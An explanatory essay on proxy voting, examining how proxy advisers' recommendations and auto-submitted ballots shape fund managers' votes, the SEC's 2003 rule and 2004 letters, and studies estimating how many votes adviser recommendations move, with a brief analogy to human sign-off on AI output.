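# When Human Approval of Recommendations Becomes Automatic: Proxy Voting and AI Sign-Off

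## How fund managers vote shares and what counts as scrutiny

Proxy voting lets shareholders vote at a company's meetings without attending them. At a public company's annual meeting, shareholders elect directors, confirm the auditor, give a view on executive pay and vote on proposals from other shareholders. They also occasionally vote on mergers. Mutual funds, pension plans and other large investors own much of the stock, and fund managers, firms that invest and vote shares for clients, often cast their votes. US law calls these firms investment advisers. A fund manager with a broad portfolio receives thousands of ballots a year, many of them within a few weeks in spring, and is under regulatory pressure in the US to vote them.

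Few fund managers study every ballot. Many pay a proxy adviser, a firm that researches company ballots and recommends how to vote. *Seven Questions About Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) reports that two of these firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have almost the entire market. Both also run websites through which clients vote, and the software can fill in a ballot with the recommended votes and send it on a set date without anyone touching it. The fund manager has formally approved every one of those votes, but the approval may not involve any scrutiny. The same problem now arises well outside finance, because people increasingly approve the advice, code and actions of AI systems in much the same way. Proxy voting is the older case, with tens of millions of recorded votes to study.

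The fund company Vanguard voted on nearly 169,000 separate items in 2018, according to John Matsusaka and Chong Shu in *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). One person working 250 eight-hour days would have about 43 seconds for each item.

### From the proxy statement to a recommendation

A ballot starts with the proxy statement, the document in which a company lists what shareholders will vote on. An invented company, for example, holds its annual meeting on a Friday in May. One director up for re-election already sits on six boards, which some investors think is more than anyone can do properly.

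ISS's *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research and Analysis* (2024) describes how ISS, the larger adviser, produces its recommendations. ISS uses its clients' holdings to identify the meetings it must cover, then obtains the proxy statement and codes each agenda item by type of issue. Staff collect data from the company's public disclosures. An analyst then writes a report with a recommendation on every item, and at least one other person with relevant expertise reviews it. In 2024 about 420 research staff covered about 51,500 meetings, or roughly 120 each, while a separate team gathered data and temporary workers helped at the peak.

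The analysts work from written rules. A proxy adviser's standard set of rules is its benchmark policy, and the resulting benchmark recommendation is the same for every client. Some rules are simple cutoffs. Glass Lewis's benchmark policy has been to recommend a vote against a director who serves on more than five boards, so our director fails that test. Other rules require judgement about the particular company. ISS revises its rules once a year, after a survey and a public comment period. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) records the latest US changes, which apply to meetings from February 1, 2026.

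So people make the recommendations by applying written rules to company filings, and software fills in and sends the ballots. The term "robo-voting" tends to blur this division of work, which may change. In October 2025 Glass Lewis (2025) announced that it would move away from recommendations based on a single house policy and, from 2027, offer clients several perspectives to choose among. It said AI made that much customisation possible, but did not specify how much of the analysis a model would do. Dina (2026), in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*, reported the firm's merger in September 2026 with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analytics.

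Companies can also check for errors at this stage. ISS lets them verify more than 400 data points used in its research, gives each company a free copy of its benchmark report on publication, and may issue a correction if someone points out an error before the voting deadline. If nobody does, the error stays in the report and reaches every client that relies on it.

### Choosing the rules

A fund manager gets the proxy adviser's benchmark policy by default, but it can use a custom policy instead. A custom policy is a set of voting rules, fixed in advance, that the adviser applies to each ballot. Some are written for the individual client. Others are ready-made and chosen from a menu of policies for groups such as Catholic institutions, labour unions or climate-minded investors.

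The choice of policy can reverse a recommendation. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024) describes a ready-made Glass Lewis policy that sets the limit at six boards instead of five, and under that policy our director passes. Over a season, Glass Lewis opposed 10.7% of executive pay packages under its benchmark policy and 58.3% under its ready-made climate policy. At S&P 500 companies in 2024, ISS recommended against 3% of directors under its benchmark policy and 33% under its labour union policy.

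Tailored rules can be much more intricate, and someone has to think through the details. Glass Lewis's policy team gave Hu and colleagues an example about the number of women on boards. Under the benchmark rule, the vote would typically go against the chair of the nominating committee whenever the number falls below a threshold. A client might apply this test only to companies whose shares have done worse than their peers' over one or three years. It might also set different thresholds for different countries, and vote against the chair of the board if the chair of the nominating committee is not up for election that year.

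Custom policies are common. About 80% of the funds in Hu and colleagues' Glass Lewis data used one, nearly all of them tailored, and ISS says clients' custom policies govern about 90% of the votes it processes. Both advisers have an interest in showing that clients make up their own minds, and "custom" policies vary in how much they differ from the adviser's benchmark. Glass Lewis grades its clients' policies as low, medium or high in customisation, and about half of the institutions that customise are in the low group, which means they made a few changes to the benchmark.

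### The ballot that is already filled in

The recommendation, benchmark or custom, then goes onto the voting platform. The client who opens the page for our Friday meeting finds a pre-populated ballot, with the recommended votes already marked. ISS delivered its benchmark reports an average of 21.7 days before US meetings in 2024, so a fund manager has time to read the report, consult its own analysts and talk to the company before submitting the ballot, with or without changes. Either way, it counts as a manual vote because a person submitted it.

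If nobody acts, what happens to the ballot depends on a setting the client chose, perhaps years earlier. With auto-submission on, the platform sends the pre-populated ballot on a set date. Hu and colleagues found that most funds on Glass Lewis's platform set it for four days before the meeting, which for our company is the Monday. Voting closes on the Thursday, one business day before the meeting. Most of the rest either have the ballot sent as soon as the recommendation arrives, which leaves no time to review it first, or keep auto-submission off, in which case a ballot that nobody submits is a missed vote. Egan-Jones, a smaller proxy adviser, submits votes automatically by default, though clients can override any recommendation or disable the feature, according to its *Seamless Vote Execution*.

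After a vote is sent, a client can still cancel or change it on ISS's platform until the cutoff. The client can also flag meetings for review by its own criteria. Formally, the client decides throughout, and ISS (2025) describes its product as "voting recommendations, not voting decisions". A critical 2017 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *“Pre-Populated” Proxy Protocols and the Narrowing of Proxy Participation*, stressed that the override works only if the institution chooses to look at the vote and changes it in time, even though the same default can determine its vote on a merger.

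### Agreeing, being influenced and not looking

Suppose three fund managers all vote against the director with six board seats, as the benchmark recommends. The first has opposed such directors for years and would have voted that way without the proxy adviser. The second learned of the six seats from the report, checked the director's attendance and was persuaded. The third firm's ballot went out on Monday without anyone opening it.

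The public record shows three identical votes, and all three fund managers agreed with the recommendation. It influenced the one who read the report, who would have voted differently without it. Only the firm with the unopened ballot accepted the recommendation without looking. Whether it was also influenced depends on how it would have voted without the recommendation, which nobody knows. A recommendation can also influence a fund manager who disagrees with it. Larcker and Tayan cite work by the legal scholar Douglas Sarro, who argues that proxy advisers matter mostly as issue spotters, steering investors' attention towards some proposals and away from others. A fund manager might look into our director only because of the recommendation, and then vote for the director despite it.

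Most of the public argument is about votes cast without review, but most of the data show only how often votes match recommendations. Matsusaka and Shu's CLS Blue Sky Blog post defines robo-voting as mechanically following recommendations, but they can measure only how often a fund family's votes match one source's recommendations, with cutoffs of 99% and 99.9%. The cutoffs need to be that high because an investor can often agree with a source without following it. ISS's benchmark recommendations opposed 3% of S&P 500 directors in 2024, so an investor who voted for every director without reading ISS's advice would still have agreed with it 97% of the time.

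Proxy advisers' influence also doesn't prove that investors are careless. Investors may follow a recommendation because it is good, or because following it is an inexpensive way to meet a regulatory obligation. Larcker and Tayan consider it unknown which of these explains the advisers' influence.

### The catch rate

The purpose of approval is to stop bad recommendations. This requires scrutiny, an examination that could end in a rejection. A person who opens each ballot and always presses "submit" is voting manually but not scrutinising the recommendations. The natural measure of scrutiny is the catch rate, the share of bad recommendations that the approver rejects.

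The approval rate does not show how carefully an approver scrutinizes recommendations. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are bad. A careful approver rejects 30 of the bad ones and mistakenly rejects 10 of the 950 good ones. That approver's approval rate is 96%, compared with 100% for an automatic approver who accepts everything.

| | Careful approver | Automatic approver |
|---|---|---|
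| Bad recommendations rejected | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 10 of 950 | 0 of 950 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 0% |

An approver who catches 60% of the bad recommendations and one who catches none can have approval rates only four percentage points apart. A 96% approval rate also does not show that the approver was careful. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were bad, someone who rejected 40 at random would also approve 96%, but would catch only two of the bad ones on average, or 4%.

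The general relation makes the trouble clear. Write b for the share of recommendations that are bad, c for the catch rate and f for the share of good recommendations wrongly rejected. Then

approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f

If 5% of the adviser's recommendations are bad (b = 5%) and the approver never rejects a good one (f = 0), the approval rate falls only from 100% with no scrutiny (c = 0) to 95% with perfect scrutiny (c = 1). A better adviser has a smaller b, so people can learn even less about the approver by counting approvals.

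Nobody has a list of the bad recommendations. In Hu and colleagues' model, the value to a fund of voting for a proposal is proportional to X + βY. X is what the proposal is worth to every shareholder alike, Y is a feature that matters to investors with particular views (whether the board oversees environmental risks, for instance), and β is how much this fund cares about that feature. A recommendation is bad for a fund if the fund would reject it knowing X and Y, so the same recommendation can be bad for one fund and good for another. As for X, the evidence that Larcker and Tayan collect on the quality of advice is mixed. One study links ISS's recommendations in contested board elections to better shareholder returns, while another finds lower returns at companies whose plans for repricing stock options met ISS's criteria. Voting data can therefore show who agreed with a recommendation and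 sometimes who looked at it, but how often funds catch bad recommendations mostly has to be inferred.

### Deciding in advance

An auto-submitted vote can still reflect a fund manager's decision. Hu and colleagues treat proxy voting as a decision in two stages, in which the manager sets the policy before the season and deals with the ballots as they arrive. A fund manager that spent weeks on the conditions in its rule about women on boards has exercised judgement, and the platform carries out that judgement when it later applies the rule and submits the vote without anyone reviewing it. Defenders of delegated voting similarly argue that it lets funds with little information vote their preferences at low cost.

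A departure from the benchmark recommendation is also not reliable evidence that the investor did its own work on the ballot, though researchers have often read it that way. A custom policy can produce departures automatically, and in the Glass Lewis data this happened on about a quarter of the auto-submitted ballots of funds with custom policies.

Fund managers differ greatly in how much they decide before a vote. Writing a tailored policy takes thought, picking one from a menu takes less, and keeping the benchmark policy may take none. Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026) raises its strongest concern about investment firms with few resources, which may leave almost all their voting to ISS and Glass Lewis.

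A policy can also direct scrutiny. Clients can have the platform alert them to certain kinds of proposal, or to companies in which they hold a large stake, and clients with custom policies can set much more specific alerts than others can. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, alerts might pick out 100, including 40 of the 50 bad ones. A person who studies only those 100 and rejects 30 of the 40 bad ones would match the careful approver's catch rate of 60%, even though 900 recommendations go through unread. So neither the share of ballots that somebody handled nor the approval rate measures the catch rate, although if nobody handles any ballots, the catch rate at the ballot stage must be zero.

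Some mistakes can be caught only at the ballot stage. Say our director gave up one of the six seats in April, but the proxy adviser's data still show six. A fund manager's carefully considered limit of five boards will then be applied as written but to the wrong number, and on Monday the platform will send a vote against a director whom the manager's own policy supports.

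## The 2003 voting rule and why following advice became the safe choice

US rules make proxy voting a duty that fund managers owe to their clients, but do not require them to hire a proxy adviser or follow its advice. Between 1988 and 2004, regulators explained how independent advice could protect a fund manager from the accusation that it had voted to please a business partner. Many fund managers came to treat the advice as protection against accusations in general.

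### Voting becomes a duty

The duty goes back to pension law. In the takeover fights of the 1980s, shareholder votes that had been routine began to decide who controlled companies. Some of the fund managers casting those votes also did business with the companies' executives. *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (2020), a comment on a later rule proposal, describes the Labor Department's first guidance as a response to letters that chief executives had been circulating.

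That guidance was itself a letter, which lawyers call the Avon letter, sent on February 23, 1988, to the chairman of the retirement board at Avon Products. The Department of Labor's *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994) summarises it. Voting a pension plan's shares is part of managing the plan's assets, so if the plan hands its assets to an investment manager, the manager normally has to vote the shares too. A manager that merely follows someone else's voting directions, or passes the job on, remains responsible. Whoever appointed the manager must monitor its voting, which requires accurate records.

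In 1990 the Department wrote again, this time to Robert Monks of ISS, adding that the plan must be able to review both the manager's general procedure and what the manager did in individual cases. A manager could therefore buy research but remained responsible for its votes. The Department's 1994 bulletin acknowledged that voting foreign shares could cost more than the vote was worth, and asked managers to weigh the cost against the benefit.

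### The 2003 rule

The Avon letter applied to pension plans. In January 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US fund managers, adopted a rule for every registered fund manager that votes clients' shares. Rule 206(4)-6, set out in the SEC's *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* (2003), makes it a fraudulent practice to vote those shares without written policies "reasonably designed" to serve the clients' best interest. The fund manager must describe the policies to clients and tell them how to get information about its votes. The policies must also cover conflicts of interest, which were the SEC's main reason for adopting the rule.

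The invented company whose director sits on six boards might also pay the fund manager to run its staff pension plan. The fund manager could then lose that contract by voting against the director. If it votes for the director, its other clients cannot tell whether it thought the director was fit for the job or wanted to keep the account. The SEC expected a fund manager in this position to get its clients' informed consent or be able to show that the conflict had not produced the vote, and it did not consider simply abstaining sufficient.

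The SEC declined to publish a list of approved procedures, but it described several ways a fund manager with a conflict of interest could show that its motives were clean. The manager could apply a policy, fixed in advance, that left it little discretion. It could suggest that the client engage someone else to decide. Or it could vote under a fixed policy "based upon the recommendations of an independent third party". Much of the later argument about the rule concerns that last clause, which addresses the manager's motives but not whether the vote was well informed.

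The SEC wrote that a fund manager that missed some votes would not necessarily breach its duty, and that abstaining might be right when voting would cost the client more than it was worth. Its example was a foreign company's ballot that required a translator or a trip abroad.

The SEC's original proposal would have made fund managers keep a record of all communications material to a voting decision, even oral ones. Fund managers objected to the burden, and the final rule's record-keeping provisions cover only material documents that they create themselves. As a side effect, which the SEC does not discuss, a firm that writes its own analysis of a ballot has to keep it for five years, available to SEC examiners, while a firm that follows a recommendation and writes nothing has no such document to keep. A companion rule, which the commissioners adopted by four votes to one (SEC, 2003), made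 mutual funds publish their votes, so outsiders could see how a fund had voted but not how much thought had gone into it.

### The 2004 letters

The rule did not define "independent". In December 2003 Egan-Jones, a small proxy adviser, asked the SEC's staff whether a firm counted as independent if it also sold governance advice to the companies it analysed. ISS sold such advice. Egan-Jones's letter quoted an official at CalPERS, California's state pension fund, who compared the arrangement to the conflicts of interest in the audit industry.

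The SEC staff disagreed with the critics in its reply, *Egan-Jones Proxy Services* (2004). It said that such payments would not generally affect a proxy adviser's independence from the fund manager, and that the rule addressed the fund manager's conflict of interest. The staff wrote that advice from an independent firm "may cleanse the vote" of that conflict, even when the recommendation suited the fund manager.

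The reply also said that before following a proxy adviser, a fund manager should establish that the adviser was competent to analyse the issues and could be impartial. If the adviser slanted a recommendation to please a corporate customer, a fund manager that followed it could breach its own duty of care. The staff suggested making the adviser disclose how much the company holding the vote had paid it.

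This was awkward for ISS, which kept the names of its corporate customers from its analysts so that they could not favour those companies. Publishing the names would have revealed them to the analysts. ISS's lawyers asked the SEC staff to confirm that a fund manager could judge ISS by its general safeguards, such as the separation between its research and corporate sales staff, without asking about each company. The staff agreed in *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc* (2004), dated September 15, the same day as the request. They still wanted fund managers to understand the adviser's business, assess whether the safeguards worked in practice, and look again when anything changed.

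The ISS letter changed what a careful fund manager had to do. Under the Egan-Jones letter, the manager might have checked on each ballot whether the adviser had a conflict of interest. Now it could instead review the adviser's procedures for handling conflicts at the start and keep up with changes. Neither letter prescribed a routine for examining the merits of the recommendations.

### How fund managers read the rules

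Fund managers interpreted the duty to vote more strictly than regulators had written it. Mutual funds abstained or failed to vote in less than 1% of cases between 2003 and 2012, according to *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2016), an early draft of a paper discussed below. The Mercatus Center's *How Proxy Advisory Services Became So Powerful* calls the SEC's caveat about missed votes "seemingly forgotten". Even specialists wrote as if the caveat did not exist. Copland, Larcker and Tayan, for example, proposed abolishing "the requirement that institutional investors vote all items". In 2020 the Labor Department noted that it had "tried to convey" in its earlier guidance that pension managers need not vote on everything (quoted in Dechert, 2020).

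The clause about independent advice also came to be read more broadly. According to Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, the SEC had hoped that fund managers would state a voting policy and that people could later see how well they had followed it (Hamilton, 2013). Pitt thought the Egan-Jones letter suggested an easier option, in which a fund manager worried about conflicts of interest could make it a policy to get a proxy adviser's view and vote accordingly.

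Such a policy is attractive even for votes without a conflict. A large fund manager may have business ties to hundreds of companies, and some of its executives may be married to directors. To use the adviser only for conflicted votes, the manager must first identify them. Following the adviser on every vote avoids that search, which is probably one reason a remedy for a few conflicted votes spread to ordinary ones. When the SEC's staff withdrew both letters in 2018, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2018) described them as having "provided comfort" to fund managers who relied on recommendations. Mehta (2018), in *SEC Withdraws No-Action Letters Regarding Reliance on Proxy Advisors*, wrote that they had "effectively provided protection".

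Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, accepted much of this account in January 2026. In his speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026) said that the agency's past actions "may have contributed" to fund managers viewing proxy advice as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor". A safe harbor is conduct that a regulator has agreed in advance to treat as compliant. Daly called the letters "something of a road map" for outsourcing votes in which the fund manager had a conflict of interest, and said the SEC had been too slow to step in when the practice spread to ordinary votes.

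It is a notable but hedged concession from an official with a case to make. Daly wants fund managers to rethink their voting policies, and the same speech accuses proxy advisers of imposing social and political views on American markets. Daly was also not speaking for the Commission as a whole. SEC Commissioner Gallagher had made a similar argument earlier, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Defenders of the rule can point out that neither it nor the Egan-Jones letter excuses a fund manager without a conflict from thinking about its vote. The sentence about independent third parties comes under the heading "Resolving Conflicts of Interest", and the letter leaves the fund manager to check the adviser's competence for itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Proxy Advisor Regulation* also counts the 2003 rule as only one of several causes of the demand for advice, and ISS was already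 in business when the Labor Department wrote to it in 1990.

The defenders accurately describe what the SEC wrote, but Daly is probably right about how fund managers used it. A compliance department choosing a voting procedure wants to know what could get the firm into trouble. The SEC's staff had described in some detail how to rely on a proxy adviser properly, but not how much research a fund manager should do for itself. A firm that trusted its own judgement therefore had less guidance to cite if anyone complained. But we can't infer from this how many fund managers would have followed their advisers without the rule. Plenty might have, because researching a single vote rarely earns back its cost.

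### What research on one vote is worth

Research changes an investor's returns only if the investor's vote decides the outcome and the research changes that vote for the better. So

expected gain = (chance the vote decides) × (value at stake) × (improvement in the decision)

and research pays only if this exceeds its cost.

Suppose a fund manager holds $2 million of a company's shares, and the right result on a proposal is worth 1% of that, or $20,000. Suppose also that the holding has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the vote, so voting correctly is worth $20 on average. If research makes the fund manager ten percentage points more likely to vote correctly, the expected gain from the research is $2. In 2003 the SEC put the cost of a compliance professional at $60 an hour, so $2 would pay for two minutes of work. With the other numbers unchanged, the holding would have to be $60 million to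 justify an hour of research.

Even the $2 belongs to the clients. A fund manager that charges them 0.5% of assets a year would collect about one extra cent.

If the whole company is worth $10 billion, the same research has an expected value of $10,000 to the shareholders as a group. Spending $500 on it would benefit the group but lose money for the fund manager that paid. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) argue in *Other People's Votes* that this mismatch would leave investors doing too little research whether or not proxy advisers existed. They think that advisers, by spreading the cost of one report over many clients, produce better-informed votes than most investors would manage alone.

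They also recognise that the same incentives discourage investors from checking the advice. The better the adviser, the less a fund manager gains financially from checking, because the recommendation is more often right already. If checking adds two percentage points of accuracy instead of ten, the $2 in the formula becomes 40 cents.

Some votes are worth researching. If a $200 million holding in a merger fight has 5% of its value at stake and a 1-in-50 chance of deciding the result, the same ten-point improvement is worth $20,000, enough to pay for a careful analysis. But a fund manager with thousands of small positions cannot research each one, and in practice doesn't feel free to leave them unvoted. Following the recommendation costs almost nothing and is easy to defend.

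### When many shareholders buy the same advice

When research is too expensive for each shareholder, they can rely on a cheaper shared recommendation from an adviser. Malenko and Malenko (2019) modeled this choice mathematically in *Proxy Advisory Firms* and concluded that the adviser improves decisions only if its information is accurate enough. The 2016 draft explains the model in detail.

An odd number of shareholders, with one vote each, decide by majority on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value. They all want the same outcome, and the adviser is unbiased. Each shareholder can pay for research that gives the right answer with probability p, buy a recommendation that is right with probability π, do both, or stay uninformed and vote at random. The value of a shareholder's own research is

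(p − ½) × (chance that the other votes split evenly)

which is the earlier formula with the stake set to one. It falls as other shareholders do more research, since informed voters tend to end up on the same side and ties become rarer.

Suppose a shareholder's own research is right 65% of the time and the adviser is right 75% of the time, at the same price. Any single shareholder does better with the adviser. But if 35 shareholders each did their own research and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, because the errors would mostly cancel out. If all 35 follow the adviser, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 75% of the time. A shareholder who switches to the adviser improves one vote but removes an independent check on the others. A sole owner of the company would take that loss into account, but a shareholder with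 one vote in 35 has no reason to.

The 97% overstates how often the majority would be right without an adviser, because research costs money and some shareholders would leave it to others. In the draft's main example, research costs each shareholder 1.5% of what the proposal could be worth to them. Without an adviser, each does the research with a probability of only 44.5%, and by the model's formulas the majority is then right about 79% of the time. Once an adviser's accuracy passes 64%, nobody does research, but the adviser makes the majority right more often than it would be without one only if its accuracy exceeds about 92%.

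The required accuracy is so high partly because of the adviser's pricing. A highly accurate adviser maximises its profit by charging a fee that only about one shareholder in six will pay, and the others vote at random. With about six followers among 35 voters, a recommendation that is right 92% of the time produces the correct result roughly 79% of the time, no better than having no adviser. If the recommendation were free, everyone would follow it, and 79% accuracy would be enough to match that result. Anything less accurate would leave shareholders worse off than having no adviser, even at no charge. A small cut in the fee helps if nobody still does research, because more shareholders follow the adviser instead of voting at random. If some still do, the cut makes decisions worse by drawing more of them away from their own research, which is why Malenko and Malenko warn that reducing proxy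 advisers' market power can do harm.

The 92% is a result of the model, not an estimate for ISS or Glass Lewis. The model assumes that uninformed investors vote at random, but in practice many would back management. As the 2019 paper notes, a large share of institutions seem to subscribe to at least one adviser, which suggests that fees are not very high, so the case of nearly free advice may be more realistic. The model also assumes that all investors want the same thing, but the popularity of custom voting policies shows that they don't.

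Proxy advice can crowd out research only if shareholders would otherwise do some. The draft accepts that if they would do none, an adviser can only help. That describes the fund manager with $2 at stake, for whom following a recommendation that is right more often than not is better than voting without information. Any harm would have to come from bigger investors who have enough at stake to do their own research but stop because the adviser's report is good enough. Hu and colleagues expect that weakening proxy advice would mostly make shareholders defer more to management and would prompt little new research. That seems right for small holdings, where too little money is at stake to justify research, but it is less clear for the largest.

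Where crowding out does happen, the checks in the 2004 letters would not reveal it. In the example with 35 shareholders, an adviser that is right 75% of the time is competent, impartial and more accurate than any shareholder's own research. A fund manager could investigate the adviser thoroughly, find nothing wrong and sensibly decide to follow it, yet the shareholders together would still choose correctly less often than they did without it. The harm depends on how many others follow the same adviser, which a fund manager cannot learn by inspecting the adviser's procedures.

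## Votes on executive pay, 2010–2011: how many votes a recommendation moves

The harm a shared adviser can do depends on how many votes its recommendations move. The best evidence comes from votes on executive pay, which the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform, required at most public companies from 2011. These "say-on-pay" votes are advisory, so a board that loses one may keep the pay plan.

In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen studied votes on executive pay from 2010 and 2011. The full paper, which they sent to the SEC (Malenko and Shen 2018), covers 2,020 votes. Pay plans that ISS supported won 93.2% of the vote on average, and plans it opposed won 68.9%. All 1,764 supported plans passed, while 29 of the 256 opposed plans failed.

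The 24-percentage-point gap does not measure ISS's influence, because the opposition could have come from shareholders who would have voted that way anyway, who found the adviser's report persuasive, or who never looked into the matter. The three votes against the director on six boards have the same possible explanations.

Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, add that some investors hire an adviser because they already agree with its rules. Choi et al. consider a recommendation to have caused a matching vote only if the investor relied on the recommendation itself and not on the facts in the adviser's report, though they accept that an adviser has some limited power through the facts it chooses to report.

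### A cutoff that worked like a lottery

Ideally, a researcher would have ISS toss a coin to decide some of its recommendations and then count the votes. One of ISS's own rules came fairly close to this in 2010 and 2011. ISS compared each company's total shareholder return, meaning share price gains plus dividends, with the median for its industry, over one year and over three. If the company was below the median on both, ISS reviewed its pay plan in depth. If it was above on either, ISS usually supported the plan without such a review. Malenko and Shen express the rule as a score:

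score = the larger of (one-year return − median) and (three-year return − median)

A score below zero triggered the review. Suppose the industry's median return is 10% over one year and 6% a year over three years. A company with returns of 8% and 5% over those periods scores −1 and is reviewed, while one with returns of 8% and 7% scores +1 and is not.

There is little reason to think the second company has a better pay plan. The medians depended on the returns of all the larger listed companies in the industry on the last day of a particular quarter, so a board could hardly control which side of the cutoff its company fell on. Yet ISS opposed about 25% of the plans just below the cutoff and only 10% of those just above it. If shareholder support is also lower just below the cutoff, ISS's recommendations are the likely cause. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity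 design.

Most companies just below the cutoff still got ISS's support, so the drop in average support understates what a negative recommendation does. To correct for this, Malenko and Shen divide one jump by the other:

effect = (fall in average support at the cutoff) ÷ (rise in the share of plans ISS opposed)

In the paper's graphs, support falls by about 5 percentage points at the cutoff and the share of plans ISS opposes rises by about 20, so a negative recommendation reduces a plan's support by about 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25 points. The paper's formal estimate, from 403 companies within five points of the cutoff, is also about 25. Strictly, this estimate applies only to plans that ISS would oppose after a review but not without one.

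Support did not drop at the cutoff in the 2012 pay votes, after ISS had abandoned the rule, or in the same companies' director elections in 2010 and 2011, to which ISS did not apply it. If shareholders had been punishing below-median returns without prompting from ISS, support should have dropped in those votes too. Companies on either side of the cutoff were also similar in size, profitability and pay, and Glass Lewis's recommendations did not jump there.

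The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 11 points, so a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 47. The jump in recommendations is also too weak in this small sample to pass the usual statistical test for such a design. Including companies up to ten points from the cutoff increases the sample to 785. The design then passes the test, and the estimate is 29 points, with an interval of about 15 to 42. The true effect could easily be 18 or 35, but it is unlikely to be as small as 5.

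Nobody can repeat the study on later votes, because the cutoff is gone. Malenko and Shen could only check that the gap in support between plans ISS opposed and plans it supported, adjusted for differences between companies, stayed at 25 to 29 points through 2014. In *Staying Alive*, a review of S&P 500 meetings by the consultancy Teneo, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) put the unadjusted gap at 28 points in the first half of 2026, up from 26 in 2025. They take this as a sign that ISS has kept its influence, but an unadjusted gap can also widen because ISS opposes only the worse plans, and ISS did oppose fewer in 2026. For directors, the gap narrowed from 18.1 points in 2023 to 12.6 in 2026, according to a chart in the full memo, Teneo's *Staying Alive ISS Continues its Influence on 2026 Voting Outcomes* (2026).

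### Who owns the company

If research is worthwhile only for large holdings, a recommendation should move more votes at companies with many small holders. Malenko and Shen tested this by splitting their sample. A negative recommendation lowered support by 41 points where institutional ownership was widely spread and by 21 points where it was concentrated. It lowered support by 38 points at companies with many shareholders of the kinds least likely to do research (institutions that trade often or hold small stakes in many companies) and by 19 points at companies with few.

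These differences are in the expected direction but uncertain. Shareholders are not randomly assigned to companies, and each estimate has a standard error of 8 to 12 points, so chance alone could produce gaps this large. *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, by Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, found a difference in the same direction in the 2011 pay votes at 1,275 large and mid-sized companies. It estimated that an ISS objection was associated with opposition from 34.4% of the shares held by institutions with smaller stakes and 24.5% of those held in large blocks.

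The biggest fund managers often reject ISS's advice. Morrison (2025) describes a table of how large investors voted on environmental and social proposals that ISS supported and the board opposed. Fidelity sided with ISS most often, in only 44% of votes.

### Why the estimates differ

Choi and colleagues estimated that an ISS recommendation shifts a much smaller share of votes, 6% to 10%, in uncontested director elections. They said that popular accounts "substantially overstate" ISS's influence. One of their methods uses the votes of individual investors, who rarely buy proxy advice, to estimate how institutions would vote if ISS did not exist.

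The answer depends heavily on whether individual investors are a good stand-in for institutions. Larcker and Tayan cite later work by Brav, Cain and Zytnick, in which ISS's opposition went with a 51% difference in support among institutions and only 2% among individuals. By the same reasoning, ISS would be credited with nearly half of institutional votes. That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that individuals and institutions judge companies differently. Director elections also differ from pay votes, and some shareholders may follow advice on one but not the other.

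Ertimur and colleagues tried to find a minimum. They assumed that institutions with large blocks do their own research, and that smaller institutions that do research reach the same conclusions on average. Then 24.5% of the smaller institutions' shares would have opposed the plan anyway. The remaining 10% or so must have been following ISS. Since smaller institutions held 57.5% of the average company, their following accounts for

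10% × 57.5% ≈ 5.7 percentage points

out of the 24.8 that went with an ISS objection. If the smaller institutions did no research at all, the figure would be close to 20 points. The minimum would also be too low if some holders of large blocks follow ISS, as seems likely.

Shu (2020) instead compared funds that buy ISS's advice with funds that do not. Advisers keep their client lists secret, but US mutual funds must publish their votes, and each voting platform formats the published tables in its own way. Shu worked out from the formatting which platform each fund family used and therefore, in most cases, whose advice it bought. Both groups vote on the same proposals, so the quality of a proposal cannot explain a difference between them. When ISS opposed a director in 2012, its customers were 17 percentage points more likely than other investors to oppose the director too, and by 2017 the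 difference was 27 points. On pay votes, the difference grew from 18 points to 26.

Funds may choose ISS because they already agree with it, which would inflate these numbers. Shu therefore looked at funds that changed platforms. On director elections where ISS and management disagreed, agreement with ISS rose by 22 points after 32 fund families joined its platform and fell by 20 points after 46 families left. Long-standing differences in outlook are therefore an unlikely explanation, although a fund might switch advisers because its views have changed. Some of the "other investors" were also buying similar advice from Glass Lewis, which biases the numbers downward.

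| | Votes | Votes moved by an ISS objection | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malenko and Shen | Pay, 2010–2011 | 25% of all votes | Companies on either side of the cutoff are alike |
| Choi and colleagues | Uncontested director elections | 6–10% of all votes | Without ISS, institutions would vote as individuals do |
| Ertimur and colleagues | Pay, 2011 | At least 5.7% of all votes | Holders of large blocks do their own research |
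| Shu | Directors, 2012 and 2017 | 17%, then 27%, of customers' votes | Without ISS, its customers would vote as other funds do |

Shu's percentages apply only to ISS's customers. At a company where those customers cast half of the votes, moving 27% of their votes shifts the total by 13.5 points. As a share of all votes, then, Shu's figure for directors in 2017 is not far above the range that Choi and colleagues found, though it looks three or four times as large. For pay, the discontinuity study deserves the most weight because it relies least on assumptions about how people would have voted without ISS.

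### Whether the advice was good

In 2011 the two main advisers often disagreed about which pay plans to oppose. Of the 1,275 plans that Ertimur and colleagues studied, ISS opposed 11.3% and Glass Lewis 21.7%. At least one of them opposed 357 plans, but both opposed only 64 (17.9% of the 357). If each had opposed the same number of plans but chosen them at random, both would have opposed about 31.

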